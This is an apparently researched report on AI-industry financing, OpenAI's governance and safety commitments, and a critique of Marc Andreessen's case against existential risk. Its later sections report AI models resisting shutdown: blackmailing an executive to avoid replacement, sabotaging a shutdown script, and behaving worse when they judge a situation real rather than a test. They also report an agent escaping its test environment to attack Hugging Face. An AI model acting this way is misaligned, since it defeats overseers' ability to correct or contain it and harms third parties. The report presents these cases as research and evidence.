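This amounts to a discount at the expense of AMD's shareholders, who end up owning a smaller part of the company. OpenAI could sell the shares to help pay for the chips. If OpenAI failed, AMD would lose orders but no invested cash, whereas Nvidia would lose its stake and might also owe rent. But Nvidia gains directly if OpenAI's valuation rises.

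Google's relationship with Anthropic resembles Nvidia's with OpenAI, because Google is both an investor and a supplier. Court documents showed in early 2025 that Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, without voting rights or a board seat. Google also sells Anthropic cloud services and access to its own AI chips, called TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. Some of the money Google invested therefore probably returns to it as revenue.

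Unlike Nvidia, Google has a leading AI model, Gemini, and could use the same chips to improve it. Nvidia develops models too, but it earns nearly all its money from hardware, so it has more reason than Google to want many labs to succeed. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon and Nvidia, so no single supplier can easily dictate terms to it.

### Who gets scarce chips

Nvidia acknowledged in its July filing that it could not fully meet demand. Kress said in November that customers renewing rentals of Nvidia's older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Early delivery is therefore valuable in itself, because a lab that waits six months for chips can fall behind a rival that paid the same price.

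Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang has said that the company tries to allocate chips fairly and avoids sending them to customers whose data centres are not ready. But this favours companies that have a building with power, and Nvidia's guarantees help determine which companies have one.

Nvidia's money can also make a new competitor viable. In July 2026 Nvidia invested in Safe Superintelligence, a lab that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started. Nvidia said the deal would let the lab increase its compute roughly tenfold and had given Nvidia rare access to the lab's research. Nvidia joined 105 funding rounds in 2026, according to Infobae's *Nvidia casi triplicó desde enero el valor de sus inversiones* (2026). Umesh Padval of the venture firm Seligman Ventures told the press that everyone felt safe when Nvidia was among the shareholders. If other investors do follow Nvidia, some of its deals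 resemble the last row of the table, where its money attracts much more from others.

This support also helps Nvidia keep out rival chips. Daniel Newman, an analyst, argues that backing neoclouds creates large customers that, unlike Google and Amazon, won't try to design their own chips. OpenAI already has its own chip, so it made a concession when it agreed to fill the Ohio campus almost entirely with Nvidia's. Competition authorities in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, China and South Korea have asked Nvidia about how it allocates supply and about its investments in companies that develop AI models.

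Nvidia's power over who can compete has limits. Google now sells TPU systems to outside customers, and Anthropic developed frontier models without depending on Nvidia. A new lab without revenue has fewer options. Dharmesh Thakker of Battery Ventures doubts that Google, Amazon, Microsoft or AMD would finance such labs as readily as Nvidia has.

### Burry, Cisco and the risk of a wider collapse

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accuses Nvidia of overreaching by financing its customers. In November 2025 he wrote that real end demand was tiny and that suppliers were funding almost all the customers. He had bet against Nvidia's shares, so he stood to gain if others agreed.

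Nvidia's sales do not support the broader claim. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the October quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). These companies pay mostly from their own profits and borrowing, although some of what they buy serves labs that depend on investors. Even if every dollar Nvidia spent on shares in other companies had come back as an order, those orders would make up only about a fifth of its revenue for the nine months to October, which was about $294 billion.

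But the same calculation for a year earlier gives only 3%. Nvidia told analysts in November 2025 that its investments were a small fraction of its revenue, which was true then but is much less true now. The calculation also leaves out orders that outside lenders paid for because Nvidia had guaranteed the rent.

Burry has also compared Nvidia with Cisco, which made much of the equipment for the early internet. Around 2000, Cisco and its competitors lent young telecommunications companies money to buy this equipment. Many of the borrowers went bankrupt when investors stopped funding them. Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of unsold inventory in 2001, and its shares lost more than 80% of their value.

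Cisco had committed roughly $2.4 billion to customer loans, about an eighth of its annual revenue and nearly a year's profit. Nvidia's guarantees equal about a quarter of its annual revenue at the current rate, but less than six months' profit. So Nvidia has promised more relative to its sales but could absorb a loss more easily. Customers are also using its chips heavily, whereas telecommunications companies laid far more cable than anyone needed at the time. But today's high rents are only weak evidence about demand in the 2030s, when most of the Ohio leases will be running.

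The greater danger is that a sharp fall in demand for AI would cause several losses at once. Nvidia would sell fewer chips, its shares in labs would lose value, and tenants would be more likely to default. It would also struggle to find new tenants, because other companies would need less compute too. James Kisner of Water Tower Research calls Nvidia "double exposed", and the guarantees add to that exposure.

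Such losses could spread to landlords, banks and the pension funds that own Nvidia's shares. Some investors reacted immediately to news of the possible $250 billion guarantee, and the price of insurance against a default on Nvidia's bonds had its largest rise within a day since active trading in it began the previous November.

Huang defended the investments in August, saying they would bring "tremendous returns" and that "the risk is low", as Axios' *Nvidia almighty* reported. Kress argued that if one customer changed its plans, others could use the same systems, according to Fortune (2026). Labs would account for only about a quarter of Nvidia's business the following year.

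Kress's argument is sound if a single lab fails while demand remains strong, but it doesn't help much in a general downturn, when other customers would also cut back. The returns are uncertain too. Nvidia recorded $23.7 billion of gains on its shareholdings in the first half of its fiscal year, mostly unrealized, but only $1.8 billion in the following quarter, after a $1 billion loss on private holdings.

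By November Nvidia had become more cautious. Kress told analysts that the company would examine customers more closely and put its suppliers first, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026).

### Whether the deals speed up development

While chips are scarce, Nvidia's financing mostly affects who gets them. Without Nvidia's $30 billion, OpenAI might have raised the money elsewhere or rented less compute. If it had rented less, another company would probably have used the chips. The financing therefore speeds up frontier development only if that other company would not have been a frontier lab.

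Nvidia's sales may be shifting towards the kinds of customers it finances. AI clouds, industrial companies and enterprises made up 44% of its data-centre revenue in the October quarter, up from about 31% a year earlier. But the year-on-year rise was much smaller in the previous quarter, from 41% to 45%. The category also includes many companies that Nvidia does not finance, so the effect of its financing may be small.

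Over several years, the deals could increase the total supply of chips. Nvidia's support for labs makes them more likely to be able to pay for chips, so Nvidia can place larger orders with its own suppliers. A supplier with such an order can build a factory that it would not otherwise risk building. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April to $390 billion in October.

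Not all of the $390 billion will produce additional chips. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year purchases of memory, which is already a bottleneck. Until suppliers add capacity, some of that money will buy memory that would otherwise have gone to AMD and Google.

The Ohio guarantee may bring forward construction that OpenAI could not finance alone, but it will not add compute before 2028. Even without it, a hyperscaler with better credit might have built something similar elsewhere. Nvidia's financing has probably sped up frontier development only modestly so far, mostly by giving labs a larger share of existing chips. It could matter considerably more from about 2028 if demand holds up.

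The deals also make it more expensive for a lab to slow down. OpenAI's affiliate will owe rent in Ohio for 20 years even if OpenAI delays a model for safety reasons. OpenAI could use the chips to serve customers during a pause in training, which would cover some of the cost. But a long delay that reduced its revenue would make a default more likely. After a default, Nvidia would lose chip sales and might have to pay part of the rent.

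## OpenAI: investors' terms and the change from nonprofit to company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders to repay. Its founders wanted to develop AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase from the time quoted in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019). It has since changed its structure twice to raise more money, and investors openly pressed for the second change. Their influence on particular safety commitments is harder to establish.

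### The capped-profit company of 2019

In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) said that it needed billions of dollars for compute and staff, and that no existing legal form would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

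Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap. For the first investors, the cap was 100 times their investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

Investors could require little in return for their money. They signed an agreement that the company's duty to OpenAI's Charter, its 2018 statement of principles, came first, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. OpenAI later advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

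The Charter also included an unusual safety commitment that OpenAI would stop competing with another careful project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. In 2019 OpenAI repeated that it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's main cloud supplier. OpenAI had said that March that it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products, and that it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had built safe AGI. It began selling access to its models in June 2020. By 2023, ChatGPT was very popular, Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and several hundred employees held valuable equity. The nonprofit's legal powers had not changed since 2019, but many more people stood to lose money if it used them.

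### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board then had six members, including Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other four made the decision and did not need anyone else's consent. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

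Several venture investors, including Thrive Capital and Khosla Ventures, wanted Altman back. Reuters reported that some investors considered suing the board, but they had a weak case because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Thrive had been preparing to buy employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation, and the crisis put that sale in doubt.

Microsoft had more leverage. It supplied OpenAI's compute, had a licence to its technology and, according to the news site Semafor, had not yet handed over most of its latest $10 billion investment. On 20 November its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured all of them of jobs.

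The board agreed to Altman's return late on 21 November. One of the four directors, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on a new board. Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

The order of events suggests that staff mattered more than investors. The directors resisted investors all weekend, approached Anthropic about a merger (Anthropic declined), and appointed another interim chief executive on Sunday night. They relented only after the employees' letter threatening to leave. But Microsoft's offer of jobs made that threat far more credible, because the employees could leave as a group and keep working with the same technology and compute. The planned share sale also gave many of them a financial reason to want the old leadership back. The venture firms had little power of their own, since they had no votes and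 could not offer jobs on that scale.

It is unclear how much safety concerns contributed to the dismissal. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes.

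So the crisis is better evidence of the limits of the board's power than of investors overruling a safety decision. The board had a legal right to replace the chief executive, but could not uphold its decision against opposition from the staff and Microsoft, the company's main supplier. A future board that wanted to stop a dangerous project would face the same difficulty if employees and Microsoft supported the project.

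### Money that depended on a restructuring

According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, the crisis also set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation in a round led by Thrive. The press reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company and remove the cap on their returns within two years.

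SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a much larger round in March 2025, worth up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. Most of the money was to come at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by then, the total would fall to $20 billion. Across the two rounds, $26.6 billion depended on a change in OpenAI's legal form.

These terms are the best-documented case of investor pressure on OpenAI, and OpenAI did not deny it. When it announced its plans in December 2024, it wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness" at the scale of funding it now required. Altman later said that a capped-profit structure had made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not now that there were many strong competitors. OpenAI also argued that a successful company would give the nonprofit more money for its charitable work.

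The December plan would have turned the company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have owned shares and run charitable projects, but it would no longer have overseen the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign whose supporters include former OpenAI employees, points out that the nonprofit's proposed role had no explicit connection to AI safety or security.

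Several groups asked California's attorney general to intervene. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) said that one such petition rested on serious misconceptions about the company's charitable purpose and its commitment to its founding principles. By then, OpenAI had already changed the plan. In early May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

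Outsiders do not know whether any investor had insisted on ending the nonprofit's control. SoftBank's finance chief said after the announcement that nothing had really changed for SoftBank, and the company paid the rest of its investment in December 2025, so ending that control was probably not essential to getting the money. Removing the cap on returns may have been essential, since the 2024 investors had asked for this and the compromise still removed the cap.

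### The 2025 recapitalisation and its safety conditions

OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors own the rest.

The end of the cap helps the nonprofit if OpenAI does moderately well and costs it a great deal if OpenAI does extremely well. Suppose that under the old caps investors and employees could have received $300 billion in total (an invented figure) before the nonprofit received anything:

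| Total paid out to all owners | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $405 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $520 billion |

The comparison leaves out later share issues, which reduce the Foundation's percentage, and a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Removing the caps also gives investors more reason to favour a risky strategy with a small chance of enormous profit, because an investor who has reached a cap gains nothing from further growth.

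The attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalisation in exchange for commitments on safety and control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists Delaware's conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, sets out similar conditions in more detail.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. This right comes with a special class of shares, Class N, so the Foundation keeps it even if new investors reduce its 26% stake. On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

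The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can order safeguards or halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.

These conditions are much stronger than what OpenAI proposed in December 2024. They are also easier to enforce than its 2019 promises, because California can take a dispute to court and OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone. OpenAI took the investors' money and ended up, at least on paper, with firmer safety duties than it had planned, because of state officials rather than investors.

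The arrangement has several gaps. Most directors could still serve on both boards, because Delaware asked only that the Foundation have at least two directors who are not on the company's board within a year, and Kolter counts as one of them. The Foundation's board may give up its Class N shares. The agreements explicitly let the committee halt a release, but they do not mention halting a training run. Profit counts if a proposed delay is a business decision but not if it is a safety issue, and someone has to decide which it is.

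Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman is arguably a counterexample, but the board had to reverse it within five days. The new conditions do not prevent employees or a large supplier from applying the same pressure again.

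### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, challenged the change in court. He accused Altman and Brockman of turning a charity into a moneymaking business without his knowledge, and sought about $134 billion. Musk also controls a competing lab, xAI, so he stood to benefit if OpenAI lost.

In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that Musk had sued too late. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the nine jurors deliberated for two hours. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims.

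The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that the jurors answered only questions about timing, so they never considered whether OpenAI had wronged the charity. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought substantial evidence supported the jury's finding, which will make an appeal difficult. Fortune (2026) noted that the verdict could clear the way for a stock listing. The verdict removed a large financial threat to OpenAI's investors, but it is not evidence that the restructuring was fair.

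### The promise of 20% of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. The team aimed to find, within four years, a way to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

This amount was large at the time, but it was fixed. By OpenAI's figures, it had about 0.2 gigawatts of compute in 2023, and a fifth of that would have been only about 7% of its compute in 2024 and 2% in 2025. These percentages are rough because "secured" could include compute OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

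OpenAI seems not to have provided even that compute. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter, reported that the team never received the promised compute and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it would integrate the work into its other research, and Altman acknowledged that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

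OpenAI has never published figures showing whether the team got its promised share of compute. The promise did not include a schedule or name anyone outside management who could check. None of the conditions the attorneys general set in 2025 reserves compute for safety research.

There is no public evidence that an investor asked OpenAI to withhold the chips. Investors may have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI had to keep growing to justify its valuation in the next funding round, and serving ChatGPT's customers and training new models required the same scarce chips. But managers who wanted to stay ahead of Google might have made the same choice without outside shareholders. OpenAI's handling of the pledge is strong evidence that it failed to keep a safety commitment, but much weaker evidence that investors were the reason.

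### The clause about rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing such a model. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so it needs safeguards while it is still in development.

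The 2025 version includes an exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements for a capability if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

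There is a reasonable argument for such a clause. If a rival released a model that helped untrained people make a known biological weapon, attackers blocked by OpenAI's strict filters could use that model instead. The filters would then prevent little harm, but OpenAI would still lose legitimate customers in biology.

But a second dangerous model can add risk if it is cheaper, more capable or easier to use. OpenAI's leaders also judge for themselves whether the conditions hold. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and may do so without waiting for the company's internal safety advisers, although the board can reverse it. If several labs had the same clause, one careless competitor could allow all of them to lower their safeguards to just above its own.

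Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. They included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic had put a similar exception in its own safety policy in 2024.

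OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the exception as a response to changes among frontier developers, and no document links it to a request from investors. Investors matter here mainly because they fund several competing labs at once, which makes it more likely that some lab will release a risky model early and give the others grounds to relax their rules.

A more direct test of the framework came in the summer of 2026. In mid-July an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In early August OpenAI found that its next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put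 its largest planned run on hold. It also expanded its monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitored. (The figure has nothing to do with the Superalignment pledge.)

ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) reports Altman as saying that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outpaced safety. By pausing, OpenAI accepted costs and delays shortly before it asked investors for another $30 billion, so a lab that depends on outside capital can still slow down. But the pause was short, and it came after a public failure that may have worried investors too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

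OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and described stronger safeguards for its release. OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, less than three months after OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The exception for rivals may therefore change or disappear.

### The funding rounds of 2026

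In February 2026 OpenAI announced far more funding than it had ever raised, a $110 billion round that included $30 billion from Nvidia. According to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), Amazon committed $50 billion and SoftBank $30 billion. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion and valued the company at $852 billion. Some of the money was again conditional. Amazon would invest $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only once OpenAI met conditions that the announcement did not specify.

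The next round went less well. OpenAI postponed its stock listing and set out to raise $30 billion or more from private investors. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. It had first sought $1.4 trillion according to NDTV, or $1.5 trillion according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*. The $1.25 trillion valuation was still 47% above March's. The investors included SoftBank, Sequoia, Founders Fund, Andreessen Horowitz and a group from the United Arab Emirates.

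OpenAI reduced its funding target to $20 billion and had still not closed the round in early December. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports investors' complaints about the valuation, the reliability of OpenAI's spending commitments and the way it presents its revenue, but none about safety. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by 70% in the third quarter, and it expects revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

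For now, though, it has an operating loss of about $13.5 billion a quarter. At that rate $11 billion would last about two and a half months, although an operating loss is not the same as cash spent, and OpenAI can also draw on the money it raised in March. It now plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Until then it will have to borrow or raise more money from private investors, who have more power to set terms than they did in March.

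## Marc Andreessen's argument that AI poses no existential risk

Marc Andreessen, the best-known critic of the idea that AI could end humanity, co-created the Mosaic web browser as a student and later co-founded Netscape. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz started the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, usually called a16z, which invested in OpenAI's latest round. The firm manages over $90 billion, according to Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen will a16z go public*. It has also invested in xAI, Mistral, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab, and in companies that build on the labs' models, such as Cognition, which makes a coding agent.

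In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later Altman, Dario Amodei and hundreds of researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 6 June a16z published Andreessen's reply, a 7,000-word essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. Andreessen said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

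### The argument of the 2023 essay

The part of the essay about existential risk comes down to five claims:

1. AI is a program that people build, own and control. Animals have drives because evolution made them compete to survive. AI is not alive, so it has no wants or goals and will never decide to kill anyone.
2. People fear it because they have always told stories about inventions that turn on their makers, from Prometheus to *The Terminator*, and because every important technology sets off a moral panic. Belief in AI risk has also turned into an apocalypse cult.
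3. The claim that AI could kill everyone is unscientific. Its supporters offer no test that could prove them wrong, and they can't say how anyone would recognise that danger was close.
4. Some supporters of regulation are sincere ("Baptists"), and others would profit from rules that keep out competitors ("Bootleggers"). The Bootleggers usually get their way, so regulation would end up protecting large companies.
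5. The greatest danger is that China comes to dominate AI. The West should therefore develop and use AI as fast as it can.

Of Andreessen's arguments, only the claim that AI is not alive and does not want anything would rule out an AI takeover. A fear can be correct even if it comes from myth and the people promoting it stand to gain. Andreessen concedes that a moral panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. If nobody could test the risk, its size would be unknown, which would not show that it is zero.

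Andreessen accepts that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He would deal with them by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. This is a reasonable answer to fraud, but a much weaker answer to engineered diseases. Prosecution doesn't deter an attacker who is willing to die, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in a day.

Andreessen also thinks that nobody could restrict AI without a totalitarian world government, because AI is only mathematics and code. This argument is more convincing for small models than for frontier ones, which need data centres large enough to see from the air. But if the cost of reaching a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, it falls about 90-fold in three years, so controls on large data centres would delay the risk rather than prevent it permanently.

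### Goals without life

The argument for existential risk needs AI to have goals only in the sense that a chess program does. A chess program is not alive and feels no desire to win, but it will sacrifice its queen to force checkmate, and the easiest way to predict its moves is to assume that it is trying to win. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on the blog of another venture firm, Point Nine, singles out the sentence in which Andreessen infers that AI has no goals because it is not alive. It suggests that the sentence packs an unusual number of questionable assumptions into very few words.

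Andreessen has a better argument from evolution. Animals fight over food and status because the ancestors that did so left more offspring. Language models aren't trained that way, so there is little reason to expect them to hate people or enjoy power. But training does select for behaviour that earns a reward, so a model without a survival instinct could still learn to resist a shutdown that would interrupt its task.

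Researchers have looked for this behaviour since Andreessen wrote. In June 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers by giving them control of a fictional company's email. The messages showed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%. Anthropic had built the scenario to leave the models few other ways of reaching their goals, so these rates are weak evidence of how often models would attempt blackmail in ordinary use.

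Palisade Research, a nonprofit, had OpenAI's o3 work through maths problems and warned it that a shutdown was coming. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment and made clear that the shutdown took priority over the maths problems, the sabotage stopped. They concluded that conflicting instructions had confused o3 and that it was not trying to survive.

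That finding supports Andreessen's view on motive and suggests that clearer instructions can fix some of these failures. It gives less support to his comparison of AI to a toaster, because a toaster does not disable its own off switch for any reason.

Andreessen's claim that people control AI is true legally but only partly true in practice. Olson (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that Amodei admits researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face, which OpenAI did not intend. If AI becomes "the control layer for everything in the world", as Andreessen expects, even rare failures of control could do great harm.

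### Fear as myth and moral panic

History partly supports Andreessen's scepticism. People have predicted disaster from many technologies and have usually been wrong, so a new prediction of this kind should start with a low probability. But the historical record can't contain a case of human extinction, because no one would have survived to record it. Deliberate effort by governments and some luck have so far kept nuclear weapons from destroying civilisation. Even within a16z, Torenberg (2026) writes in *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* that no "iron law" makes every invention good for humanity.

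Sharp (2026) makes a milder version of the complaint about panic in *Some of All Fears*, calling anxiety about AI rational but describing ten days of public debate that September as "absurd and irresponsible". One can agree with this criticism of the debate and still think the risk is serious.

Many AI researchers share the concern, so the comparison to a cult fits badly. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Researchers who build AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects, and worried ones may have been more likely to answer. Still, the worried researchers are a large part of the profession rather than a small group in the Bay Area. They include Geoffrey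 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with Yann LeCun, who is not worried.

### Whether the risk is testable

The argument for existential risk has several steps, and researchers can test many of them separately, even though nobody can run an experiment on extinction. They can check whether models pursue goals that nobody gave them, act differently when there are signs that they are being watched, and have the skills to cause a disaster. Andreessen had a stronger case in 2023, when there were few results on any of these questions.

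Anthropic's blackmail experiment gave some evidence on how a model behaves when it thinks it is being watched. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably being tested. OpenAI defined its "Critical" level of dangerous capability before it found in 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Setting a threshold in advance is one answer to Andreessen's question about how anyone would know that danger was close, though OpenAI chose the threshold itself and a serious cyberattack is far less severe than extinction.

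Evidence can also make people less worried. In October 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes existential risk very seriously, discussed in *AI #191* a new claim that most neurons in a neural network each have a single meaning people can understand. He wrote that this made his estimate of the difficulty "substantially lower". In the same post he also noted several recent incidents of misaligned behaviour.

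Some advocates do leave themselves open to Andreessen's objection. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that existing training methods are almost certain to give a powerful AI preferences that its makers did not want. Critics reply that a claim about existing methods needs evidence from existing models, and that the book offers very little. Someone who treats bad behaviour in a test as confirmation and good behaviour as possible deception has a similar problem. The suspicion is reasonable, because models do sometimes recognise tests, but anyone who holds it should say what result would change their mind.

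Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, has stated the demand for evidence more usefully. In 2024 he argued that regulators should first identify AI's marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with a computer and a search engine. Evaluators can measure this, for instance by comparing how well novices plan a dangerous biology experiment with an AI model and with only the internet.

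Once the risk has been measured, there is still the question of who should act on it. In *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), Andreessen argues for letting the free market decide AI's future. But while customers will punish a company whose product fails them, they have much less reason to punish one whose product works well for them and endangers strangers.

### Baptists, Bootleggers and the big banks

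The economist Bruce Yandle introduced the phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983 to explain bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers quietly benefited because legal shops were closed. In Andreessen's version, the bootleggers are AI executives who want a government-approved cartel. His worry is legitimate, because if a licence cost $50 million in testing and paperwork, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a new company might never start.

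Andreessen's main evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, the banking law Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that the law was supposed to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", that the big banks captured it, and that they are now much larger. In dollars, the combined assets of JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup and Wells Fargo rose by roughly half, from about $7.2 trillion at the end of 2008 to $11 trillion at the end of 2022. But the American economy grew by about three-quarters over the same years, so the four banks' assets fell from about 49% of annual output to 43%.

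A better argument for his side is that very few new banks opened after 2010, compared with more than a hundred in a typical year before the crisis. But Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve estimated that at least three-quarters of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation, mainly because low interest rates made banking less profitable.

Banks also lobbied for weaker rules. In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from the strictest supervision. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked for such a change, grew quickly and then collapsed in March 2023, three months before Andreessen's essay. Self-interested companies can therefore support either stricter or weaker rules. Mowshowitz describes a draft AI bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 as weaker than the leading proposal there. Circulating such a bill may well be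 self-interested, but it isn't an attempt to shut out competitors with harsh rules.

Dodd-Frank was meant to prevent another financial crisis, and large banks now hold considerably more capital against losses than they did in 2008. Even if the law had also helped those banks, that would not show that it failed. An AI law could likewise favour large labs and still reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Whether such a law would be worthwhile depends partly on how dangerous it would be for a few companies to control AI.

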